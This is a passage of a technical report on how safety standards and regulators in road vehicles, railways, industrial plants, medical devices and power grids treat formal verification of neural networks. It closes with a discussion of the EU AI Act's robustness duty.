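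A runtime monitor can avoid part of the problem here too. A landing system could compare the runway position from its camera with the position from satellite navigation and a stored map, and alert the pilot if they disagree. But this comparison cannot help detect a vehicle that has just driven onto the runway, because no map shows it.

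## What evidence do road vehicles need?

Driverless taxis already depend on neural networks to interpret camera images in functions where an error can kill someone. EASA does not yet accept neural networks in aircraft functions that critical. No major road regulator asks for a mathematical proof about the network. Some regulators audit the manufacturer and test the vehicle before sale, while others mostly act after something has gone wrong.

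### The standards engineers work to

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: how badly it could hurt people (1 to 3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (1 to 4), and how hard that harm would be for a driver or bystander to avoid (1 to 3). The total sets the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, the car industry's version of an assurance level. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

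Suppose a car might fail to brake for a pedestrian in town. The harm could be fatal (3) and the situation is common (4). If most drivers could step in and brake in time, the third rating is 2 and the level is C. With no driver, the third rating rises to 3 and the level to D.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 grades methods for checking a unit of software by level:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
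| Tests based on the requirements | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Semi-formal verification, such as simulating a design model | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal verification | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |

The standard never rates formal verification "highly recommended", even at level D, so a developer can choose other methods. It also requires confidence in software tools, so anyone relying on a neural network verifier would face much the same questions as in aviation.

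A network can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when the hardware and software are working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard, which ISO 26262 does not. It concerns the "safety of the intended functionality", which means hazards that arise because the design isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tests and fixes the known hazardous scenarios, then searches for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low. If a controller has only a few inputs, a verifier can help with this search by finding every region where a stated rule fails, but it can't find a scenario that nobody has described mathematically.

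ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both approaches to AI components in road vehicles. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard. The developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, manages the training and test data, and builds an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety requirements may cover robustness, but the specification sets no universal ε and no minimum certified accuracy, so the developer has to choose the perturbation set and justify it. Both a proof of local robustness and test results could support the argument.

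### How a vehicle gets approved

Regulators ask for less than Guidotti (2022) claims in *Verification of Neural Networks for Safety and Security-critical Domains*, which states that industrial applications in fields such as the car industry "require formal guarantees on the behavior of the algorithms and models used".

European countries, Japan and many others use type approval, which means a national authority has to confirm that a new model meets the rules before the manufacturer can sell it. Many of these rules are UN regulations, and countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals under it.

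UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. An amendment later raised its original speed limit of 60 kilometres per hour to 130. Assessors audit the manufacturer's safety analysis and processes, run tests on a track and drive the car on public roads. Under the regulation, they should be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

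One of its rules is exact enough for a verifier. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The other vehicle must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Multiplying by v turns the rule into a distance, v²/12 + 0.35v, which is what a car needs if it reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the distance is 11.8 metres. An engineer could try to prove that a braking controller obeys this rule at every speed it covers, but the regulation asks for audits and tests.

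The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. Its approach combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence), simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after sale. A manufacturer may include a proof in the safety case, but the approach doesn't require one.

The European Union's own rules for fully automated vehicles, in force since 2022, also rely on audits, tests and reporting from vehicles in service. The rules give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indication of acceptable risk. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's driverless cars would have needed a little over a third of that time to cover their whole recorded distance.

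The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test vehicles after they go on sale, investigate defects and order recalls, and it requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Some states add conditions, such as the permits California requires for driverless cars. An American manufacturer can therefore put a driving network on the road without first showing a federal regulator any evidence that it is robust.

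Safety ratings also depend on driving tests. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026), a protocol for rating new cars in Europe, assesses adaptive cruise control in encounters with cars, motorcyclists, and vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

### Stickers on stop signs

In the best-known attack on a driving network, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would classify it as a speed limit sign. The attack succeeded on every image taken in the laboratory and on 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. The classifier was a research network that no commercial car used.

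Seven years later, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions in particular cars. But most did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested.

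One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, usually until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must then fool the network in every frame. If frames were independent, stickers that worked on 84.8% of them would fool the network ten times in a row only 19% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so the figure could be much higher. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one wrong frame may be enough.

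These results are evidence against judging a car by its classifier alone. One system may tolerate most of the errors of a classifier with poor robust accuracy, while a single error may mislead another system. The results also show that an ε-ball is a poor model of this threat, because a sticker changes a small part of the image by a large amount.

A verifier can handle a sticker in one position by letting the pixels under it take any value. But an 8-by-8-pixel sticker fits in 3,249 positions on a 64-by-64-pixel image, and each position needs its own proof unless the verifier can group them. Two such stickers have more than five million combinations of positions, and proofs for all of them would cover only one photograph of one sign.

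### What researchers have verified

The verified driving networks range from sign classifiers to tiny controllers. The results from Ladner and colleagues are those of α,β-CROWN in VNN-COMP 2026.

| Network | Size | Property | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three German road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The label stays correct in an ε-ball | 0 proved, 36 counterexamples, 9 undecided | Ladner and colleagues |
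| Road-sign detector (CCTSDB-YOLO) | About 100,000 parameters | Not described | 11 proved, 28 counterexamples | Ladner and colleagues |
| Distance to the vehicle ahead, from generated images | 0.5 to 68 million parameters, including the generator | The estimate stays close to the requested distance | 8 proved, 12 counterexamples, 1 undecided | Ladner and colleagues |
| Adaptive cruise control, network alone | Not described | Not described | 34 proved, 16 counterexamples | Ladner and colleagues |
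| Adaptive cruise control, closed loop | Five layers of 20 neurons | The car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | Proved by all four tools | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Simple car model steering to a target | One hidden layer of 500 neurons | The car reaches the target within 10 seconds | Proved by three tools | Sasaki and colleagues |
| Steering in a crosswind | Two inputs | The car never leaves the road | Proved with no time limit | Daggitt and colleagues |

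The sign classifiers are binarised, so most of their weights are either −1 or 1, which saves memory and power. They also use a step function that jumps between −1 and 1, which hampers gradient attacks and makes linear bounds loose. Their creators chose three test images for each network and five values of ε from 1 to 15, presumably on the 0–255 scale. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. An engineer who had used only PyRAT might have thought these networks much safer than they are.

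The two classifiers that take larger images are also less accurate on unaltered signs from other countries. They label 95–96% of the German test images correctly, but only about 88% of Belgian ones and 82–84% of Chinese ones, even though the comparison includes only sign types that appear in the German set. A car that crosses a border could lose more accuracy than checks within a small ε-ball would show.

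On the 50 instances for the cruise control network alone, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so each must have reported a counterexample to at least one property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. The organisers' rule for borderline counterexamples would explain why they penalised none of the three tools. A car maker can avoid such disputes by asking for a slightly larger gap than safety requires.

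The closed-loop cruise control proof is more informative because Sasaki and colleagues describe the whole scenario. The lead car travels at 32 to 32.2 metres per second and the following car at 30 to 30.2, with 79 to 100 metres between them. The lead car then brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. The network must keep the following car more than 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds behind the lead car, which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the network keeps this gap if the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and immrax proved it for a controller that acts continuously.

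This is one mild scenario, in which the lead car is still travelling at about 23 metres per second after five seconds. A car in an emergency can brake several times as hard. The slowest proof took only about three seconds. Dividing each car's speed range, from 10 to 40 metres per second, into steps of 0.2 gives 22,500 combinations, which would take about 19 hours at that rate. Covering other gaps and harder braking would multiply the work, and some of the proofs would probably fail, but a manufacturer could still run the computation.

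Nothing similar is feasible for the cameras. Guidotti describes a project to build an electronic rear-view mirror that uses neural networks to spot relevant objects. Its four cameras each produce up to 60 images a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. One image contains about 6.2 million colour values, over 700 times as many as in the object-detection benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026. The project's favoured YOLO detector had 109 convolutional layers, compared with 11 in the 2021 competition's benchmarks. Guidotti proposed verifying only the most relevant part of such a network, or removing neurons to make it smaller. Both are sensible ways to get some proof, but the first leaves the rest of the network unchecked and the second requires the manufacturer to install the smaller network.

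### Why the industry relies on scenarios, fleets and sensors

A manufacturer needs evidence about the whole car, including its sensors, planning software and brakes. Simulation can run all of these together. Engineers describe a scenario, such as another car cutting in, by a few numbers, perhaps the gap, the difference in speed and how fast the other car moves sideways. Testing every combination of 20 values for each takes 8,000 runs, and engineers can add more runs where the car came close to crashing. The runs can still miss a failure between two tested values, and their results can be wrong if the simulated sensors behave differently from real ones.

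Cars on the road encounter situations that nobody thought to simulate. A company can record these situations, add them to its training data and replay them against each new version of the software. It can also run a new version, without giving it control, in cars that the old version is driving, and examine the moments when their outputs differ.

Sensors of different kinds fail for different reasons. Glare that blinds a camera has little effect on radar, which measures distance with radio waves. Radar cannot read a sign, but a stored map can show that a junction has a stop sign even if stickers cause the camera system to misread it. The map won't include a temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning.

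ISO 26262 gives manufacturers a further reason to combine components. If two components are sufficiently independent and either can prevent the hazard, the developer may divide a level D requirement between them. Under one permitted division, a manufacturer could assign level D to a simple runtime monitor and only ordinary quality management to the driving network. The monitor is ordinary code with a few inputs, so its developer can use the formal verification that the standard recommends at level D.

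The industry already has formal rules that such a monitor could enforce. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A following car at speed v keeps a safe distance from a lead car at speed w if the gap is at least

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here ρ is the following car's reaction time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can guarantee, and B is the hardest braking expected of the lead car. The first three terms add up to the following car's stopping distance, and the last term is the lead car's stopping distance.

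Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and B = 8 metres per second squared. If the following car can guarantee braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 39 metres. On a wet road where it can guarantee only 4, it needs 79 metres. The 52 metres in the cruise control benchmark would be enough in the first case but 27 metres too short on the wet road. A proof that the monitor enforces the formula would hold in both cases, but the car would be safe only if someone had chosen b correctly for the road surface.

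### Is that enough?

Manufacturers have a good case for doing without proofs about perception. Nobody can formally specify the main requirement for a pedestrian detector, and local robustness is a poor substitute if the likely dangers are glare, occlusion and unfamiliar objects. Money spent on certifying ε-balls might prevent more deaths if spent on another sensor or better night-time data. A car, unlike an aircraft, can also usually stop when its perception system is uncertain. Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which shows that a company can reach a good level of safety without such proofs.

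But that record belongs to one company, and the public learned of it only after the cars were in service. A new entrant has no such record, and under American federal rules it need not provide an equivalent before it starts. Fleet data also provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, because a weakness can stay harmless for millions of miles until someone exploits it. Auditors can confirm that a manufacturer looked carefully for such weaknesses, but not that it found them all.

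The case against the current rules is strongest for controllers and monitors whose inputs are a few physical measurements. Regulators can already state what these components must do, as the cut-in rule in Regulation 157 shows, and verifiers can prove or disprove properties of small ones in seconds. If a manufacturer offers only test results, an assessor could reasonably ask why there is no proof. For a camera network, the assessor would do better to ask how the car behaves when the network is wrong.

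## Which other domains ask for formal evidence, and what does general law add?

Safety standards for railways and industrial plants included formal proof long before anyone proposed using neural networks in either. Both industries grade software by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sets a maximum tolerable rate of dangerous failures at each level for functions that run continuously. The table lists these rates, the testing time the rule of three implies for them, and the ratings for formal techniques in IEC 61508 and in EN 50128, the 2011 railway software standard.

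| Level | Highest tolerable rate | Failure-free hours needed | Formal proof in IEC 61508 | Formal methods in EN 50128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | No recommendation | Recommended |
| SIL 2 | 1 per million hours | 3 million | Recommended | Recommended |
| SIL 3 | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| SIL 4 | 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

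The recommendations get stronger as testing becomes less practical. Demonstrating SIL 4 by testing would require running one machine for about 34,000 years. A developer may omit a "highly recommended" technique but must justify the alternative.

### Railways

EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 as the European railway software standard in 2023. According to MathWorks, which sells tools for designing such software, the new standard rates formal methods "highly recommended" at all four safety integrity levels. Railways have long used formal proof. Engineers wrote the safety software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, with the B method, which involves proving that each more detailed version of a design agrees with the one before.

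None of this helps neural networks, because EN 50716 discourages their use in the same functions. Critical Software's *AI in Railway Software* interprets the standard's table of design techniques as prohibiting machine learning in the software architecture at every SIL. The table makes no recommendation for or against it in software below SIL 1.

A draft amendment from April 2026, part of which appears in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would keep these ratings and add guidance. It explains that the ratings don't apply directly to support tools, such as an AI system that drafts test cases. It also lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving:

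- The training data may leave out situations that occur in practice.
- Testers cannot tell how much of the trained software's behaviour their tests cover.
- It is hard to check that the network has learned the intended function.
- Small changes to the input can mislead the network.

Under the second problem, the draft states that the structure of trained software is not "analysable", and that static analysis (checking a program without running it) therefore cannot supplement the tests. That is too sweeping, because bound propagation is a form of static analysis of trained networks. The objection is stronger for a network that detects obstacles on the track.

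Researchers on KI-LOK, a German project on autonomous trains, used proof outside the neural network instead of proving properties of the network itself. They analysed the train's steering system with the B method and added a program that checks the output of the signal-detecting network while the train runs, on the same principle as a runtime monitor on a car (Gruteser et al., 2024).

### Industrial plants

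Chemical plants and similar sites follow IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to the process industry. *Formal Verification of PLCs* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) notes that both standards recommend formal methods. But IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks in the systems that shut a plant down in an emergency, according to *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego et al., 2025). Plants normally keep those systems separate from everyday control, so a manufacturer can use a neural network to run the process and conventional software to shut it down.

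In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class under existing safety standards. For the second, they have to identify the properties that matter and find additional methods of showing that the technology has them. For the third, no known methods are sufficient. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives advice but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would set them.

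Fink and colleagues say that TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC's standard on neural network robustness all recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They also describe how these documents divide the work of writing a property. A safety engineer states what must not happen, a control engineer turns this into limits on physical quantities, and a formal methods specialist translates the limits into a form that a verifier can read. These specialists often misunderstand one another, so they may have to revise the property several times.

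CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has tried this on a cooling tower for its Large Hadron Collider. The tower's controller predicts how each possible command would affect the temperature and picks the best one. A neural network can approximate this calculation with much less computing. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues examined such a network for use on a programmable logic controller, the rugged computer that runs most industrial equipment.

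One property required the network to be able to command fan speeds in a given range. Verifiers prove statements about every input, whereas this property needs only one suitable input, so the engineers reversed the question:

1. They asked the verifier to prove that the network never commands a speed in the range.
2. If the proof succeeds, that part of the fan's range is out of reach and the network fails the requirement.
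3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the counterexample is an input that produces a speed in the range, so the network meets the requirement.

*BE ICS activities*, a set of CERN slides on the project, lists four methods that the team compared: the star-set verifier nnenum, the general theorem prover Z3, CERN's own PLCverif, and ordinary testing. PLCverif analyses the controller's code, so it can catch mistakes that engineers introduce when they convert the network. But Fink and colleagues found this kind of tool unsuitable for deep networks or ones with many inputs, because there are too many possible states and floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation to analyse. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a proof about the deployed code of a very small network and a proof about the model of a larger one. At the time of the slides, CERN had not yet deployed the cooling-tower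 network.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for interpreting medical images. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers for test results on data kept separate from the training data, broken down by patient group, and for plans to monitor performance after sale, but not for formal proof. The guidance treats inputs crafted to mislead a model as a cybersecurity threat. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, sets requirements according to how badly a failure could hurt someone, but leaves the choice of verification method largely to the developer.

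This is reasonable for a diagnostic network, because doctors make mistakes too, and a trial with a few thousand patients can show whether the network makes more. A proof of local robustness would still be useful for showing that small differences between scans of the same patient cannot change the diagnosis, though it could not show that the diagnosis was right. ISO/IEC point out that two such scans are never identical, because the patient's position shifts slightly and processing adds noise.

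The case for proof is stronger for a device that acts by itself. An automatic insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. With 100,000 users, an error that occurs once in a billion decisions would happen about ten times a year, and no clinical trial is large enough to find it.

Some of these pumps choose a dose by predicting the patient's blood glucose, and researchers have trained networks to make the prediction. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) used bound propagation to check whether such networks predict lower glucose when insulin is increased, as basic physiology requires. Networks with ordinary training failed this check even though they predicted real patients' glucose accurately. One likely reason is that people take extra insulin when they eat, so in the records a large dose often comes just before a rise in glucose. A pump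 that relied on such a network might respond to dangerously low glucose by giving more insulin. The researchers then trained networks whose predictions met the requirement, with little loss of accuracy.

This example shows what a proof can add to test results. The test data came from the same records as the training data and contained the same misleading pattern, so high test accuracy did not reveal the problem. Daggitt and colleagues' proof that a model of a medical device stays safe indefinitely also concerns a controller with a rule that someone could write down.

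### Power grids

Grid operators repeatedly calculate how much each power station should generate to meet demand without overloading any line or transformer. The calculation is slow for a large grid, and a neural network can approximate it far faster. The network is then a surrogate, like the ones Airbus has studied for braking distance, and engineers already know exactly which physical limits apply.

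In North America, mandatory reliability standards require operators to keep the power grid within its limits and to prepare for the sudden loss of a major component. These standards cover how the grid performs and do not require proofs about a neural network that helps run it.

Venzke, Qu, Low and Chatzivasileiadis (2020) used mixed-integer programming to find the worst error such a network could make for any demand in a given range. As in Ducoffe's stability check for surrogates, the verifier computes the largest amount by which any output, here the load on a power line, can exceed its limit. On grids with up to 300 connection points, the proved worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst case found by sampling. The worst errors were at the edges of the range of demand used in training, and training on a wider range reduced them.

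They used a simplified, linear model of the grid. The full equations for alternating current contain sines, cosines and products, which are harder to bound than a ReLU. VNN-COMP 2025 included a benchmark of this kind, ml4acopf, which Kaulen and colleagues list in the extended track rather than the regular one. Tumlin and colleagues' proofs of voltage limits covered a grid with only 24 connection points.

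Grid operators often have an easier option than proof. They can use the ordinary equations to check each setting the neural network proposes, which takes much less time than finding the best setting, and fall back on the slow calculation if the setting fails. A proof matters more if the neural network has to act too quickly for operators to do this.

### The international standard on formal methods

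ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 standard on using formal methods to assess neural networks, is not specific to any sector. It defines four properties, which the table illustrates with a network that controls a car's brakes.

| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the inputs change | Does a 1-metre error in the measured distance leave the braking command almost unchanged? |
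| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the inputs change | How much can the command change over all speeds from 10 to 40 metres per second? |
| Relevance | How the inputs rank by their effect on the output | Does distance affect the command more than outside temperature does? |
| Reachability | Whether the system can get into a given set of states | Can the car ever come within 2 metres of the obstacle? |

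Local robustness is a kind of stability. A developer can assess stability by setting a threshold and checking it, or by looking for the largest region over which the output stays stable.

For the assessment, the developer first builds a mathematical model that captures everything the network can do, then states the requirement mathematically, and finally applies a formal method. The developer must define the domain, meaning the set of possible inputs, by clear attributes. For a face detector, these might include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and a range of camera angles. A stability criterion must state the input values, the output values and the expected property, and it must hold across the whole domain, not just for every example in a test set.

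The standard also covers the rest of the network's life cycle. During design, developers can use formal methods to identify which features the network recognises. During verification, they measure the effect of perturbations and cover parts of the input domain. Once the network is in operation, they check whether its robustness has changed.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract invokes them. This one also lets the developer choose the input domain and the threshold. A manufacturer could follow it and prove stability over an input domain too small to matter, so a buyer who writes the standard into a contract should specify the input domain too.

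### The robustness duty in EU law

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The European Commission's summary page, *Article 15*, lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should take measures against. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. The Act does not specify a value for ε or a minimum score.

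An amendment adopted in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet, and the date and the route depend on the product:

| Type of system | Examples | How Article 15 applies | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Safety components in electricity supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
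| Products in Annex I, Section A | Medical devices that need outside assessment | Directly, though the Commission may limit overlaps with sector law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, in Annex I, Section B | Industrial robots | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
| Other products in Annex I, Section B | Aircraft, road vehicles, trains | Through sector rules | When those rules change |

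The last route is the weakest because Article 15 does not bind the manufacturer directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes rules for these sectors, as EASA is doing for aviation. For medical devices, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit how far Article 15 applies.

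Two further provisions narrow the duty. A component counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A network that only makes a machine more efficient usually falls outside this definition. Also, a manufacturer that sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities are the main exception and must comply by August 2030.

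### Can testing alone satisfy Article 15?

The Act requires testing and does not mention formal proof. Under Article 9, providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, which suits statistical evidence better than proof. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance guide, *Article 15*, lists completed and recorded robustness test reports among the ways to show compliance. A provider can therefore offer test results as its only evidence of robustness, although the system's design must also include safeguards, such as backups and defences against attack.

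Harmonised standards could make this more definite. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it has met the corresponding requirements. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's page for the robustness standard, gives the project's starting date as 4 August 2026, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply.

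A manufacturer may use ISO/IEC 24029-2 to support its case, but following the standard brings no presumption of conformity. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a catalogue entry for the planned European version, still lists it as in development and records no progress since January 2023.

An assessor could read "as resilient as possible" as requiring a proof about a small controller, but hardly about a large image network. Until the robustness standard appears or a court rules on the wording, whether a proof is required will depend on the assessor.

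### The domains compared

| Domain | Main rules | Status of formal evidence | Typical network | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DO-178C with DO-333; EASA guidance | Accepted in place of some tests; encouraged for networks | Collision avoidance with five inputs | Several ACAS Xu properties, with counterexamples to others |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262; ISO/PAS 8800; UN Regulation 157 | Recommended for software at levels C and D; regulators do not require it | Camera perception; cruise control | A car keeps a safe distance for five seconds in one mild scenario |
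| Railways | EN 50716 | Highly recommended for conventional software; the standard discourages networks in safety functions | Signal and obstacle detection | Properties of the software around the network |
| Industrial plants | IEC 61508; IEC 61511 | Recommended for conventional software; IEC 61511 does not consider networks | Controller that imitates a slower calculation | Selected control properties of a cooling-tower network |
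| Medical devices | FDA guidance; IEC 62304; EU AI Act from 2028 | Not requested | Image diagnosis; glucose prediction | More insulin always lowers predicted glucose, in networks trained to obey this rule |
| Power grids | Reliability standards; EU AI Act from 2027 | Not requested | Fast substitute for power-flow calculations | Limits on the worst overload, for simplified grids with up to 300 connection points |
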